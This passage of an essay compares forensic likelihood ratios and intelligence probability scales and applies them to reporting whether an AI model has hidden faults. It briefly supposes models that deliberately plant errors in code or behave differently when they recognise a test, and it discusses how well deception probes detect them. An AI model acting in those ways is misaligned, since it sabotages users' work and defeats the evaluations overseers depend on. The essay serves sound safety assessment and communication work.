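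The fallacy helped to convict Sally Clark, an English lawyer whose two baby sons had died suddenly. Xu and Vinci (2023), in *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It*, recount that a paediatrician put the chance of one such natural death at 1 in 8,543 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring was wrong because brothers share genes and surroundings, so one death may make another more likely. Even a correct figure would only have been the probability of two natural deaths. The jury needed to compare it with the probability that a mother would kill two babies, which is also tiny. Statisticians who later made that comparison found it favoured natural deaths. Clark spent three years in prison before a second appeal freed her.

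An executive could make this mistake with the improved coding probe, which has a likelihood ratio of 90 for a hit. If they read 90 as the odds that the model is faulty, they would conclude that the chance of a fault is 99%. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the correct figure is 8%.

### Putting ratios into words

ENFSI lets experts report the ratio as a number, a phrase or both. Its guideline gives this scale as an illustration, with two ways of phrasing each step:

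| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first proposition over the alternative | The findings are ... if the first proposition is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No support for either | equally probable |
| 2–10 | Weak support | slightly more probable |
| 10–100 | Moderate support | more probable |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong support | appreciably more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong support | much more probable |
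| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong support | far more probable |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong support | exceedingly more probable |

For ratios below 1, the expert swaps the propositions and inverts the ratio. When the coding probe raises no alarm, the ratio in favour of a sound model is 4.75 for the original probe and 9.9 for the improved one, and both count as weak support. The three published sets of error rates for deception probes, taken at face value, give only weak or moderate support. A developer whose probe has a 90% detection rate would need more than 3,300 independent trials on sound models with no false alarms to claim "strong support" for a fault.

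Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, attached words to ranges of ratios in his *Theory of Probability* (1939). In 1987 the forensic scientist Ian Evett proposed a scale for courts. The US DNA working group SWGDAM describes its steps as limited, moderate, strong and very strong support, and notes that British and Irish laboratories adopted a verbal scale in 2009, before ENFSI did. The boundaries are conventions. Jeffreys called a ratio above 100 "decisive", whereas ENFSI calls a ratio of 101 "moderately strong".

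A word therefore means little unless readers have the scale, and even then it covers a wide range of likelihood ratios. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* gives three versions of the same finding about fibres: "50 times more support", "between 10 to 100 times more support" and "moderate support". If a model has a 10% chance of a fault, a ratio of 10 raises that to 53% and a ratio of 100 raises it to 92%. ENFSI requires experts to work out the ratio before choosing the phrase and to indicate the ratio's order of magnitude in the report. Each laboratory must also use one scale for all its disciplines, so that "strong" means the same for glass as for DNA. A developer could likewise use one scale for probes, NLAs and behavioural tests.

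"Moderate support" describes only how much a finding changes the odds of a proposition, so the proposition can still be very unlikely. A hit from the improved probe gives moderate support for a fault, but there is still a 92% chance that the model is sound. The zipper tab gives "moderately strong support" for a proposition whose odds are still 5 million to 1 against.

Both propositions may also be false. A finding could strongly favour "this model plants errors on purpose" over "this model writes sound code" when the model is merely careless. ENFSI points out that a likelihood ratio provides no information about propositions other than the two it compares.

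### R v T

In 2010 the English Court of Appeal considered the case of a man known as T, who had been convicted of murder partly on footwear evidence. An expert had compared marks at the scene with T's Nike trainers. In his notes he estimated that one shoe in five had the same sole pattern, one in ten would fit the size, and half of those would show similar wear. Multiplying 5 by 10 by 2 gave him a likelihood ratio of 100. In his report he omitted these figures and wrote that there was a moderate degree of scientific evidence that T's shoes had made the marks.

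The judges quashed the conviction. They objected that nobody had reliable figures for how many such shoes were in circulation, so the ratio depended on which estimate the expert chose. They also objected that he had not disclosed the calculation, and that the word "scientific" made his opinion sound more precise than it was. They ruled that experts should use such formulas only for DNA and any other field with a firm statistical basis, and not for footwear. Footwear examiners could still give opinions based on experience.

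Many forensic statisticians thought the ruling was a mistake. Thirty-one people signed a position statement in 2011, and *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) still calls the judgment "an infamous example" of courts misunderstanding the subject. Critics replied that a likelihood ratio is a way of reasoning and doesn't require a database. An examiner who relies on experience must also have some idea of how many other shoes would match, and the defence cannot challenge that idea if the examiner never puts it into numbers. The critics also pointed out that an expert who reports a ratio has not calculated the probability of guilt.

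The judges had good reason to worry about guesswork, although the critics were right about the logic. Morrison and colleagues cite a test in which handwriting examiners estimated how common particular features were and were off by an average of 20 percentage points. If a feature occurs in 5% of people's writing and an examiner guesses 25%, a likelihood ratio that should be 20 becomes 4.

ENFSI's guideline, published five years after the judgment, addresses the complaint about secrecy. Experts may use personal estimates, but they must state them as numbers, document the basis for them, and not mislead readers about how much research supports them. These rules make a bad estimate easier to challenge, but someone still has to test an expert's estimates to find out whether they are good.

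### The international standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since written a standard for the whole forensic process, ISO 21043. Its five parts cover vocabulary, the recovery of items, analysis, interpretation and reporting. ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025) sets requirements for interpretation in all forensic disciplines. These requirements apply whether an expert reaches an opinion by direct judgement or with a statistical model.

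The standard covers how to frame questions and propositions, assign and communicate the weight of evidence, and reduce cognitive bias. It allows both probabilistic and categorical opinions, which suggests that a laboratory can comply without always reporting a likelihood ratio. Part 4 supports expressing likelihood ratios in words, and Part 5 recommends showing readers the whole verbal scale.

In *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025) advise laboratories that want to go further to use transparent, reproducible methods that produce likelihood ratios, and to calibrate and validate these methods under casework conditions.

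### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Even specialists who accept likelihood ratios disagree about what a court should do with one. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that an expert's ratio cannot simply replace the recipient's:

1. Bayes' rule describes how one person should revise their own beliefs. The prior odds, the likelihood ratio and the posterior odds all belong to that person.
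2. Evidence does not determine a ratio by itself. Someone has to decide which scenarios to consider, how much weight to give each one, and which statistical model to use.
3. Reasonable people can make these choices differently and reach different ratios from the same evidence.
4. Bayes' rule therefore gives jurors no reason to multiply their own prior odds by an expert's ratio, unless it is close to the ratio they would have reached themselves.
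5. To judge whether it is close, they need to see how much the ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions.

Lund and Iyer illustrate this with a textbook case in which an examiner compares ten measurements of glass from a broken window with five from fragments on a suspect. Three ways of smoothing the same data on 2,269 glass samples gave likelihood ratios of 196, 184 and 72. On ENFSI's scale, the first two are "moderately strong" support and the third is "moderate".

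One proposal is for experts to start with strict assumptions, relax them step by step and report the range of likelihood ratios at each step. The set of assumptions is called a lattice, and the widening ranges are called an uncertainty pyramid. In a simulation with fingerprint software, the highest similarity score among 100,000 pairs of prints from different fingers was 36. For a score of 37, the data therefore gave a lower limit on the likelihood ratio but no upper limit.

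The coding probe raises the same issue. Its likelihood ratio for a hit was 28, assuming that 5% of sound models specialise in reviewing insecure code. Another expert might accept all the probe's error rates but think that 20% of sound models are reviewers. The ratio would then be about 9, and the verbal rating would fall from "moderate support" for a fault to "weak support".

Taroni, Bozza and colleagues had already argued, in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty* (2016), that experts should give the court a single likelihood ratio rather than a range. They regard a probability as a statement of how uncertain a person is, given what that person knows, so they think there is no true likelihood ratio for the expert to estimate with some error. In their view, an expert who doesn't know how common a feature is should average over the possibilities, and the result already includes the expert's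 doubt. They consider it a confusion to put an interval around that result, because the interval would express uncertainty about the expert's own uncertainty.

Suppose a specialist thinks the improved probe's false-alarm rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The probability of a false alarm is then 1%, and the likelihood ratio for a hit is 90. If the specialist learned which rate was correct, the ratio would become 180 or 60, but 90 is the right number to use until then. The earlier calculation that allowed for a 20% chance of a failed probe worked the same way.

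Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) replied to Lund and Iyer in a short commentary. They cite a proof by I. J. Good that the weight of evidence must depend on the likelihood ratio. The proof assumes that the weight depends only on the probabilities of the evidence under the two propositions. If an unrelated coin toss lands heads and is added to the evidence, both probabilities halve, but the weight should not change. Only the ratio of the two probabilities stays the same under every change of this kind. This is a good reason to use ratios, but it leaves open whose probabilities should go into them.

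Some authors come close to wanting courts to accept an expert's ratio without questioning it, although other defenders of the practice say nobody wants this. Cuellar recommends that decision-makers update their beliefs directly with the expert's ratio, though she mentions Lund and Iyer's objection and suggests further work on it. *In Defence of Subjectivity*, by Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, also keeps a strict division in which experts provide the ratio and the court assigns the prior odds.

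Supporters of likelihood ratios also disagree among themselves. *Uncertainty and LR* (2016) accepts the framework but disagrees with Taroni and colleagues about uncertainty in the reported value. *How can courts take into account the uncertainty in a likelihood ratio?*, by Taylor and Balding, observes that courts increasingly ask for error rates but argues against attaching such measures to a ratio.

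Taroni and colleagues are right that a person needs one number to calculate with, but as Lund and Iyer point out, someone who averages over the same possibilities with different weights may get a different number. An expert can address both points by giving a single ratio and then showing what it would be under specific alternative assumptions. ENFSI already encourages experts to check how sensitive their ratios are to the probabilities they assign. An executive would learn more from "28, or 9 if reviewing models are as common as some staff believe" than from either number alone.

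### How people understand these statements

Psychologists have tested whether people understand likelihood ratios, usually with invented criminal cases. In many experiments, participants estimate the odds before and after reading the forensic evidence. Researchers divide the second estimate by the first to get an "effective" ratio, then compare it with the ratio in the evidence.

Kristy Martire and colleagues found a problem with weak evidence in experiments published in 2013 and 2014. When an expert reported "weak or limited" support for the prosecution, the typical participant became less inclined to think the defendant guilty. The 2014 experiment compared four ways of presenting evidence of this kind:

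| Presentation | Participants who took it as favouring the defence |
|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 64% |
| Mark on a line between the two propositions | 38% |
| Phrase with the whole verbal scale | 32% |
| Number | 13% |

Participants may have assumed that an expert with stronger evidence would have presented it. The same reversal did not appear in the 2013 experiments when weak evidence favoured the defence. ENFSI warns experts about the problem and tells them to add an explanation if a reader might misunderstand. Showing the whole scale halved the error in this experiment, but *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) expresses reservations about doing so. A developer who reports "weak support" for a fault risks reassuring readers when the finding should make them slightly more concerned.

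William Thompson and Eryn Newman (2015) gave participants DNA or footwear evidence with a likelihood ratio of either 100 or 1 million. They presented its strength as that ratio, as the chance that a random person or shoe would match, or as a phrase. Participants gave DNA more weight than footwear even when the stated strength was the same. When they answered in odds, they distinguished the two strengths of DNA evidence in all three formats, but did so for footwear only when they saw the chance of a random match. They may have doubted that a shoe print could ever be such strong evidence as a million to one.

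The same study tested for the prosecutor's fallacy by asking participants whether certain interpretations of the evidence were correct. Of those who had seen a likelihood ratio, 86% accepted at least one fallacious interpretation, compared with 78% of those who had seen a match probability and 26% of those who had seen a phrase. These figures may overstate the advantage of phrases, because the false statements contained numbers. Morrison and colleagues suggest that participants may have agreed with whatever resembled the evidence they had just read.

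In 2018 Thompson and colleagues asked people to choose the stronger of two statements. Most participants chose correctly, but 18% of those comparing match probabilities thought that 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence than 1 in 10 million. They may have just picked the larger probability, although a larger match probability means weaker evidence.

Explaining likelihood ratios seems to help little. In a 2025 experiment, Thompson and colleagues showed participants videos of an expert who reported a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000 for a voice recording. Some videos also explained what likelihood ratios mean. After excluding people whose answers could not distinguish correct reasoning from the prosecutor's fallacy, the researchers found that only 7 of the 232 participants who heard the explanation updated their odds correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 who did not hear it. The fallacy appeared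 in 13% of answers with the explanation and 17% without it, and the researchers did not take this as evidence that the explanation worked. They suggest that the explanation may have misled people because its first example used prior odds of 1, the only case in which the fallacy gives the right answer.

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers of this kind and concluded that they do not show which format is best. People nearly always gave evidence less weight than the stated likelihood ratio implied. The median participant often treated a ratio of 1 million as if it were less than 10. Participants generally gave more weight to higher ratios, but the reviewers suspect that they only distinguished whether a ratio was above or below a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450. In one experiment, ratios of 5 and 55 had about the same effect as each other, and so did ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000.

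If that suspicion is correct, it matters a lot for interpretability, where most well-supported ratios are below 100. Executives might treat a negative result from the original coding probe (a ratio of 4.75) and a positive result from the improved probe (a ratio of 90) as about equally strong evidence. Nobody seems to have tested this with executives, who may be better or worse with numbers than jurors.

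Underweighting a likelihood ratio can be reasonable. In the 2025 experiment, people who thought more highly of the testimony also gave the ratio more weight. If Lund and Iyer are right, sensible recipients would discount a large ratio that comes without test results, but experimenters usually count such caution as a failure to understand.

The reviewers recommend that future research focus on numerical ratios, perhaps with a phrase added, because phrases have no fixed meaning of their own. None of the 17 papers tested wording such as "much more probable if", ENFSI's alternative to "strong support". That wording at least makes it clear that the expert is talking about the probability of the findings.

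### Applying the practice to AI models

Developers could adopt much of this practice now. Researchers can state two propositions before they look inside a model, record what they expect to find under each, and use one scale for every method. They can leave the prior odds to assessors who have seen all the evidence. Unlike forensic scientists, who may have only a single smudged fingerprint, researchers can also run a model again, change the conditions, or train a copy to have the fault.

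Reference populations are much harder to transfer to interpretability. The examiner in the glass example could compare a fragment with measurements from 2,269 samples. A probe specialist needs to know how often the probe fires on sound models like the new one, but there may be only a few dozen comparable models, many of them descended from one another. It is also not obvious which models are comparable. Cuellar describes the same difficulty with zippers, where nobody could say whether to count those in the city or the state, or those made in one year or ten. A developer can at least state the comparison group, for example "20 earlier models from this company that we believe to be sound", so that readers do not mistake it for all sound models.

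Forensic scientists also have far more tests with known answers. Researchers can take two prints from one finger, mix them with prints from other fingers, and give them to examiners who do not know which is which. The fingerprint study that Lund and Iyer used for their imaginary recipient, Alice, included about 10,000 such comparisons. As *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* notes, a likelihood ratio does not depend on how many of the test pairs came from the same source, so researchers can include many same-source and different-source pairs.

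These tests do not copy real cases perfectly, but a print made in a laboratory is still a real fingerprint, and testing glass does not change its refractive index. Developers cannot rely on the same similarity between tests and real cases, because a planted fault may differ from one that arises naturally, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. To apply a likelihood ratio from model organisms to the model awaiting release, the specialist must judge how similar they are, and should state that judgement next to the ratio.

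In court, the defence can call its own expert and propose a different alternative proposition. But interpretability specialists and the executives who decide on deployment usually work for the same developer, where no one has the job of arguing for a proposition they have overlooked.

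## Probability words and confidence levels in intelligence analysis

Forensic experts report how strongly a finding supports a proposition and leave the court to decide how probable the proposition is. Intelligence analysts usually estimate that probability themselves. They are supposed to weigh all the available information, including what seemed likely beforehand, so that they can tell a president, for example, how likely one country is to invade another. Assessors who combine a probe's result with behavioural tests and the record of earlier models have a similar task.

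Intelligence analysts mostly express their judgments in estimative terms, words such as "unlikely" that stand for a range of probabilities. These terms are easy to confuse with forensic phrases, which describe how strongly evidence supports a claim. A finding can give "moderate support" for the presence of a fault that is still "very unlikely".

### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded that there was "a serious possibility" that the Soviet Union and its allies would attack Yugoslavia that year. A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent answered that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

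Kent then put the same question to the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording, and found that they understood it differently. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the lowest answer was odds of 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried attaching odds to 11 different phrases, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could justify. They started again from the numbers and settled on five terms:

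| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent reserved "possible" for important matters on which analysts had no basis for giving odds. He wanted them never to add an adjective to it, because "serious possibility" suggests odds without committing the writer to any. Later research gives some support to his wariness. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a synthesis of 20 studies in which different groups of people broadly agreed on what most of 52 expressions meant, but "possible" was the notable exception.

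He also disliked "suggests" and "indicates", because writers who use them rarely explain why the evidence suggested anything to them or how much weight it deserves. Anthropic uses both verbs for NLA readouts in the Mythos 5.1 card. These verbs help readers recognise an inference, but don't convey how likely it is to be correct.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent gave up trying to get his chart printed in every estimate, and vague phrases continued to cause misunderstandings. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to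 mean that the odds were favourable.

### The American and British scales

US analysts now have a standard scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015). British analysts use a "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these ranges:

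| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
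| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The scales are similar but not interchangeable. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, a phrase similar to those Kent wanted to ban. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, so an 8% chance has no obvious term.

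An estimative term describes the final probability, so it depends partly on the assessors' prior odds. When the original coding probe did not flag anything, the remaining chance of a fault was 2% or 17%, depending on those odds. The US scale calls 2% "almost no chance" and 17% "very unlikely". A reader who sees only the term cannot tell how much the probe's result contributed to the probability.

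### Confidence as a separate quantity

Analytic confidence describes how good the basis for a probability estimate is. A person who tosses a fair coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the two candidates in a foreign election might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but with low confidence, because an hour's reading could change the estimate a lot.

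ODNI bases confidence levels on the analysts' logic, the quantity and quality of their sources, and their understanding of the topic. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. PHIA also has them explain what limits their confidence and, where appropriate, how to increase it. An interpretability team could easily do the same. It might report low confidence because nobody had tested the probe on the new model, and add that running the probe on a deliberately faulty copy of the model would help.

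The US directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because the combination can be ambiguous. "We have low confidence that the model is likely to be deceptive" could mean that deception is likely but the evidence is poor, or that the writers doubt deception is likely. A 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University, released in 2024, traces the rule to complaints from senior readers. In 2013 a senior intelligence official ordered separate statements of probability and confidence in the president's daily brief, and the rule was added to the directive in 2015.

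Analysts sometimes give a confidence level without a probability. In a January 2017 report, US agencies assessed that Vladimir Putin had interfered in the presidential election partly to help Donald Trump. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this judgement, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Friedman and colleagues point out that the report's key judgements contained none of the standard probability terms. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely to be true or only thought the sources were weaker. When Anthropic changed its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty, its readers similarly couldn't tell whether it thought harm was more likely or only thought its evidence was weaker.

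Probability and confidence are separate quantities, but they are not independent. In an example from the National Intelligence University paper, an analyst can reasonably write that one imaginary country, Sylvania, will probably invade another, Freedonia, and that confidence in this judgment is moderate. But it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low, because an analyst with such a poor basis for the judgment should not be nearly certain.

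The same reasoning applies to the coding probe. A 20% chance that the probe had failed made its negative result much weaker evidence, so doubt about the method had already changed the probability. Assessors should make that adjustment first, then use the confidence statement to explain how the estimate might change if they learned more. The statement should also include their doubts about the starting odds, which may be larger than their doubts about the probe.

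US agencies agreed on the three confidence levels but not on the criteria for them, and analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default. Undefined confidence language appeared in the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. The paper's options for reform include replacing the levels. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using a percentage for the probability of a judgement and a letter for confidence in the sources. It later dropped this format, though it made the two hard to confuse.

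### What readers take the words to mean

The largest test of a probability scale on readers comes from climate science. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) define "likely" as a probability above 66%, "very likely" as above 90%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and the other saw the range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range in the sentence reduced this error, made readers' answers more alike and narrowed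 the differences between languages.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants followed the link to the IPCC table only about one time in eight. Their interpretations matched the IPCC definitions 27% of the time when they were given the link and 40% when the sentence included the numerical range. In another of Budescu's surveys, the average estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were only 10 percentage points apart, at 54% and 44%, although the IPCC uses the words for opposite conclusions.

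Part of the problem may be that the categories in the IPCC's scale overlap. "Likely" officially covers 66% to 100%, although many readers would assume it stops where "very likely" begins. Wintle and colleagues therefore tested the US intelligence scale, which has separate ranges. They gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant.

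| How readers could see the range | Overlap between the reader's range and the official one | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| By moving the mouse over the term | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

The overlap measure divides the part that two ranges share by the whole span they cover. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points of a 19-point span, so the overlap is 53%. About half the participants never opened the table or used the mouse-over feature. Participants who used either aid at least once still had much lower overlap than the group with brackets. A developer who defines "low" in an appendix can therefore expect most readers to rely on their own definitions of the word.

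When a forecast gives a numeric range, the probability word beside it may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants read an intelligence forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians. Some saw "likely" or "unlikely", some saw the term with its NATO range, and others saw only the range. People who saw numbers understood the forecast better than those who saw only words, and adding the word gave no further benefit.

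Mandel and Irwin also cite a medical experiment in which people overestimated the risk of a side effect when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it by much more when the word "common" accompanied the number.

Probability words can also affect what readers decide, even when they understand the probability. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey implied recommendations more clearly than they convey probability, whereas numbers do the reverse. For example, "It is unlikely that the model has this fault" can sound like advice to release the model.

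*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 participants, on how the wording of a probability affects readers. In one, people took "unlikely" to mean about 24% and "a small possibility" to mean about 19%. Yet when completing the sentence, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". Readers of "unlikely" were also about twice as likely to think that the scientist disagreed with colleagues. In a different experiment, a numerical range of 10–33% led people to focus on the event happening, as "a small probability" did.

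The wording did not always affect how worried people were, so we can't assume that "a small probability" always makes readers more cautious. But in an earlier computer-game study that Juanchich and colleagues cite, players evacuated less often when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". A developer should probably use a number rather than choose between these phrases by how reassuring they sound.

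Even experts disagree about what probability words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that when 19 professional avalanche forecasters were asked what "likely" meant on a scale from 0 to 100, their answers ranged from 8 to 64. An executive who asks a language model to summarise a long system card may not avoid this ambiguity either. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites research in which language models interpreted probability words much as people do, but their prior beliefs about a statement distorted their interpretations far more than people's did.

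### How much accuracy the categories lose

Even if every reader had memorized the scale, a category would contain less information than a number. This matters only if the people making the estimates can tell 60% from 70%.

Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 volunteers in a US-government-sponsored tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions covered topics such as elections and nuclear tests. The volunteers gave percentages, and the researchers rounded each one to the midpoint of a category to see how much accuracy the rounding lost.

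They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 60% to an event that happened would score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The table shows how much rounding raised the average score:

| Forecasters | Seven US categories | Three confidence levels | Two categories |
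|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their median loss of accuracy was 1.7% with the seven US categories and 55% with three levels, but a few questions inflate their average losses. For most forecasters, then, the current US scale reduces accuracy very little if readers interpret it correctly. A scale with only "low", "moderate" and "high" reduces it considerably more.

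The results for extreme probabilities are more relevant to safety. When the researchers rounded forecasts into seven equal categories, the lowest covered everything up to 14%. Rounding in that category raised the superforecasters' median error by 32%, so their distinctions between small probabilities were informative. For forecasters as a whole, rounding slightly reduced the median error, so many people who gave very low percentages would have done as well or better with a cruder estimate.

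An interpretability team that reports a 0.3% chance of a fault could belong to either group. Readers can tell which only if the team records its estimates and checks how often they prove correct. Readers cannot tell from the tournament, because its forecasts resolved after an average of 76 days. Nobody has a comparable record for predictions about hidden faults in AI models.

### The case for words

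British analysts officially express probability in words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and because PHIA worries that readers would take "55%" as more precise than it is. The US National Intelligence Council also said in 2007 that exact numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend."

Giving a range avoids most of the false precision that a single number can imply. "Between 5% and 20%" is no more precise than "very unlikely" on the US scale, and readers don't have to look it up. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* found that people's preference for words over numbers depended on the kind of uncertainty they were describing. This effect was much smaller when the researchers held precision constant, which suggests that people often choose words because they are vague.

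Words are also easier to produce than numbers, which make some readers uncomfortable. Wintle and colleagues found that people with better numerical skills interpreted the scale more accurately. Kent conceded that a "poet" among the readers might miss the point of a carefully chosen term. But words are mainly convenient for the writer. Mandel and Irwin note that senders tend to prefer words, while recipients prefer numbers.

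Analysts' reluctance to use numbers may not last once they start. Between 2004 and 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit put a score out of ten after its probability terms, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues recount that staff resisted at first, partly because the numbers looked like scientific measurements, but got used to them. The official who ran the trial thought the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements.

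Vagueness also helps writers who want to persuade. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) showed participants the true chance of drawing a red ball from a box and had them describe it to a recipient with either a number, such as "66 percent", or a phrase, such as "it is probable". The recipient then guessed the chance. Senders chose words 14% of the time when they earned more for an accurate guess, and 25 percentage points more often when they earned more for a high guess or for a low one.

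The researchers found a similar effect among academics describing research results to government policymakers. The academics chose words rather than numbers 13% of the time when their interests matched the policymakers', and 29 percentage points more often when they gained from making a result look large. Thaler and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the chance is 57% would feel dishonest writing "66%" but not "probable". Recipients did not discount the messages enough, even when they knew about the sender's incentive.

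A developer's staff have an incentive to describe a finished model as safe. They may resist it, but readers have less reason to worry if the staff commit to numbers. Ranges only partly solve the problem, because senders in the ball experiment also switched to ranges when they had a reason to persuade. A fixed scale reduces this problem because the writer cannot move a category's boundaries to suit the result.

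### When the probability is very small

Intelligence scales work best for questions such as whether a government will fall. For a catastrophe that could kill thousands of people, the important differences are nearly all below 5%. A risk of 1 in 50 is 2,000 times as large as a risk of 1 in 100,000, but the UK term for both is "remote chance". The US table starts at 1%, so it has no term for the smaller risk. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* records that the IPCC and the European Food Safety Authority have a separate category for probabilities below 1%. That category still includes both 1 in 200 and 1 in a million.

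Probability words can hide changes in the chance of a fault, as the improved coding probe shows. When the probe did not fire, the chance fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, but both are a "remote chance" in the British terms. A hit raised the chance to 8%, which is "very unlikely" in the US terms. An executive could find that wording reassuring even though the specialists have found something alarming.

Budescu recommends redefining the IPCC's terms to match ordinary usage. That would improve understanding of everyday forecasts but make this problem worse, because the public also uses "very unlikely" for probabilities well above the IPCC's limit of 10%.

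The Brier score is also a poor guide here. If forecasters give a 3% chance to an event whose real chance is 1 in 100,000, their average score is about 0.0009, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. The error barely affects the score because 3% and 0.001% are close on a scale from 0 to 1, but a 3,000-fold overestimate matters to someone deciding whether to accept a catastrophic risk.

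Safety engineers use scales that rise by factors of ten or more. Certification guidance for large passenger aircraft, for example, sorts failures into classes by their average probability per hour of flight:

| Class | Probability per flight hour | Worst effect normally allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | More than 1 in 100,000 | Minor |
| Remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Major |
| Extremely remote | 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million | Hazardous |
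| Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less | Catastrophic |

These classes can distinguish between risks that intelligence scales group together. They also link each probability to the severity of the failure, so a reader can see whether the rules allow the risk. They include a unit of exposure, which is essential because a failure with a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour has about a 1% chance of happening in 1,000 hours. The summary of the Mythos 5.1 card gives no such unit for its "low" rating.

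The words in such a scale can still mislead anyone who doesn't have the numbers. "Remote" means 1–5% to an American intelligence analyst and at most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour to an aircraft engineer. European guidance on medicines defines a "rare" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* combined studies of how people interpret such words and found an average estimate of 10% for "rare", at least 100 times the rate in the European definition.

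A finer scale also doesn't provide the evidence needed to use it. Developers who relied on testing alone would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Aircraft engineers usually reach very small figures by combining the failure rates of separate parts. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This method requires the failures to be independent, which AI developers have much less reason to assume. For example, two probes may both miss a fault because the model represents it in an unfamiliar way.

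The coding probe has a one-in-five chance of not working on the new model, so a negative result from it can cut the odds of a fault at most fivefold. Assessors who start from odds of 1 to 1,000 can therefore reach about 1 to 5,000 with this probe. They need other evidence to report odds as low as 1 to 100,000.

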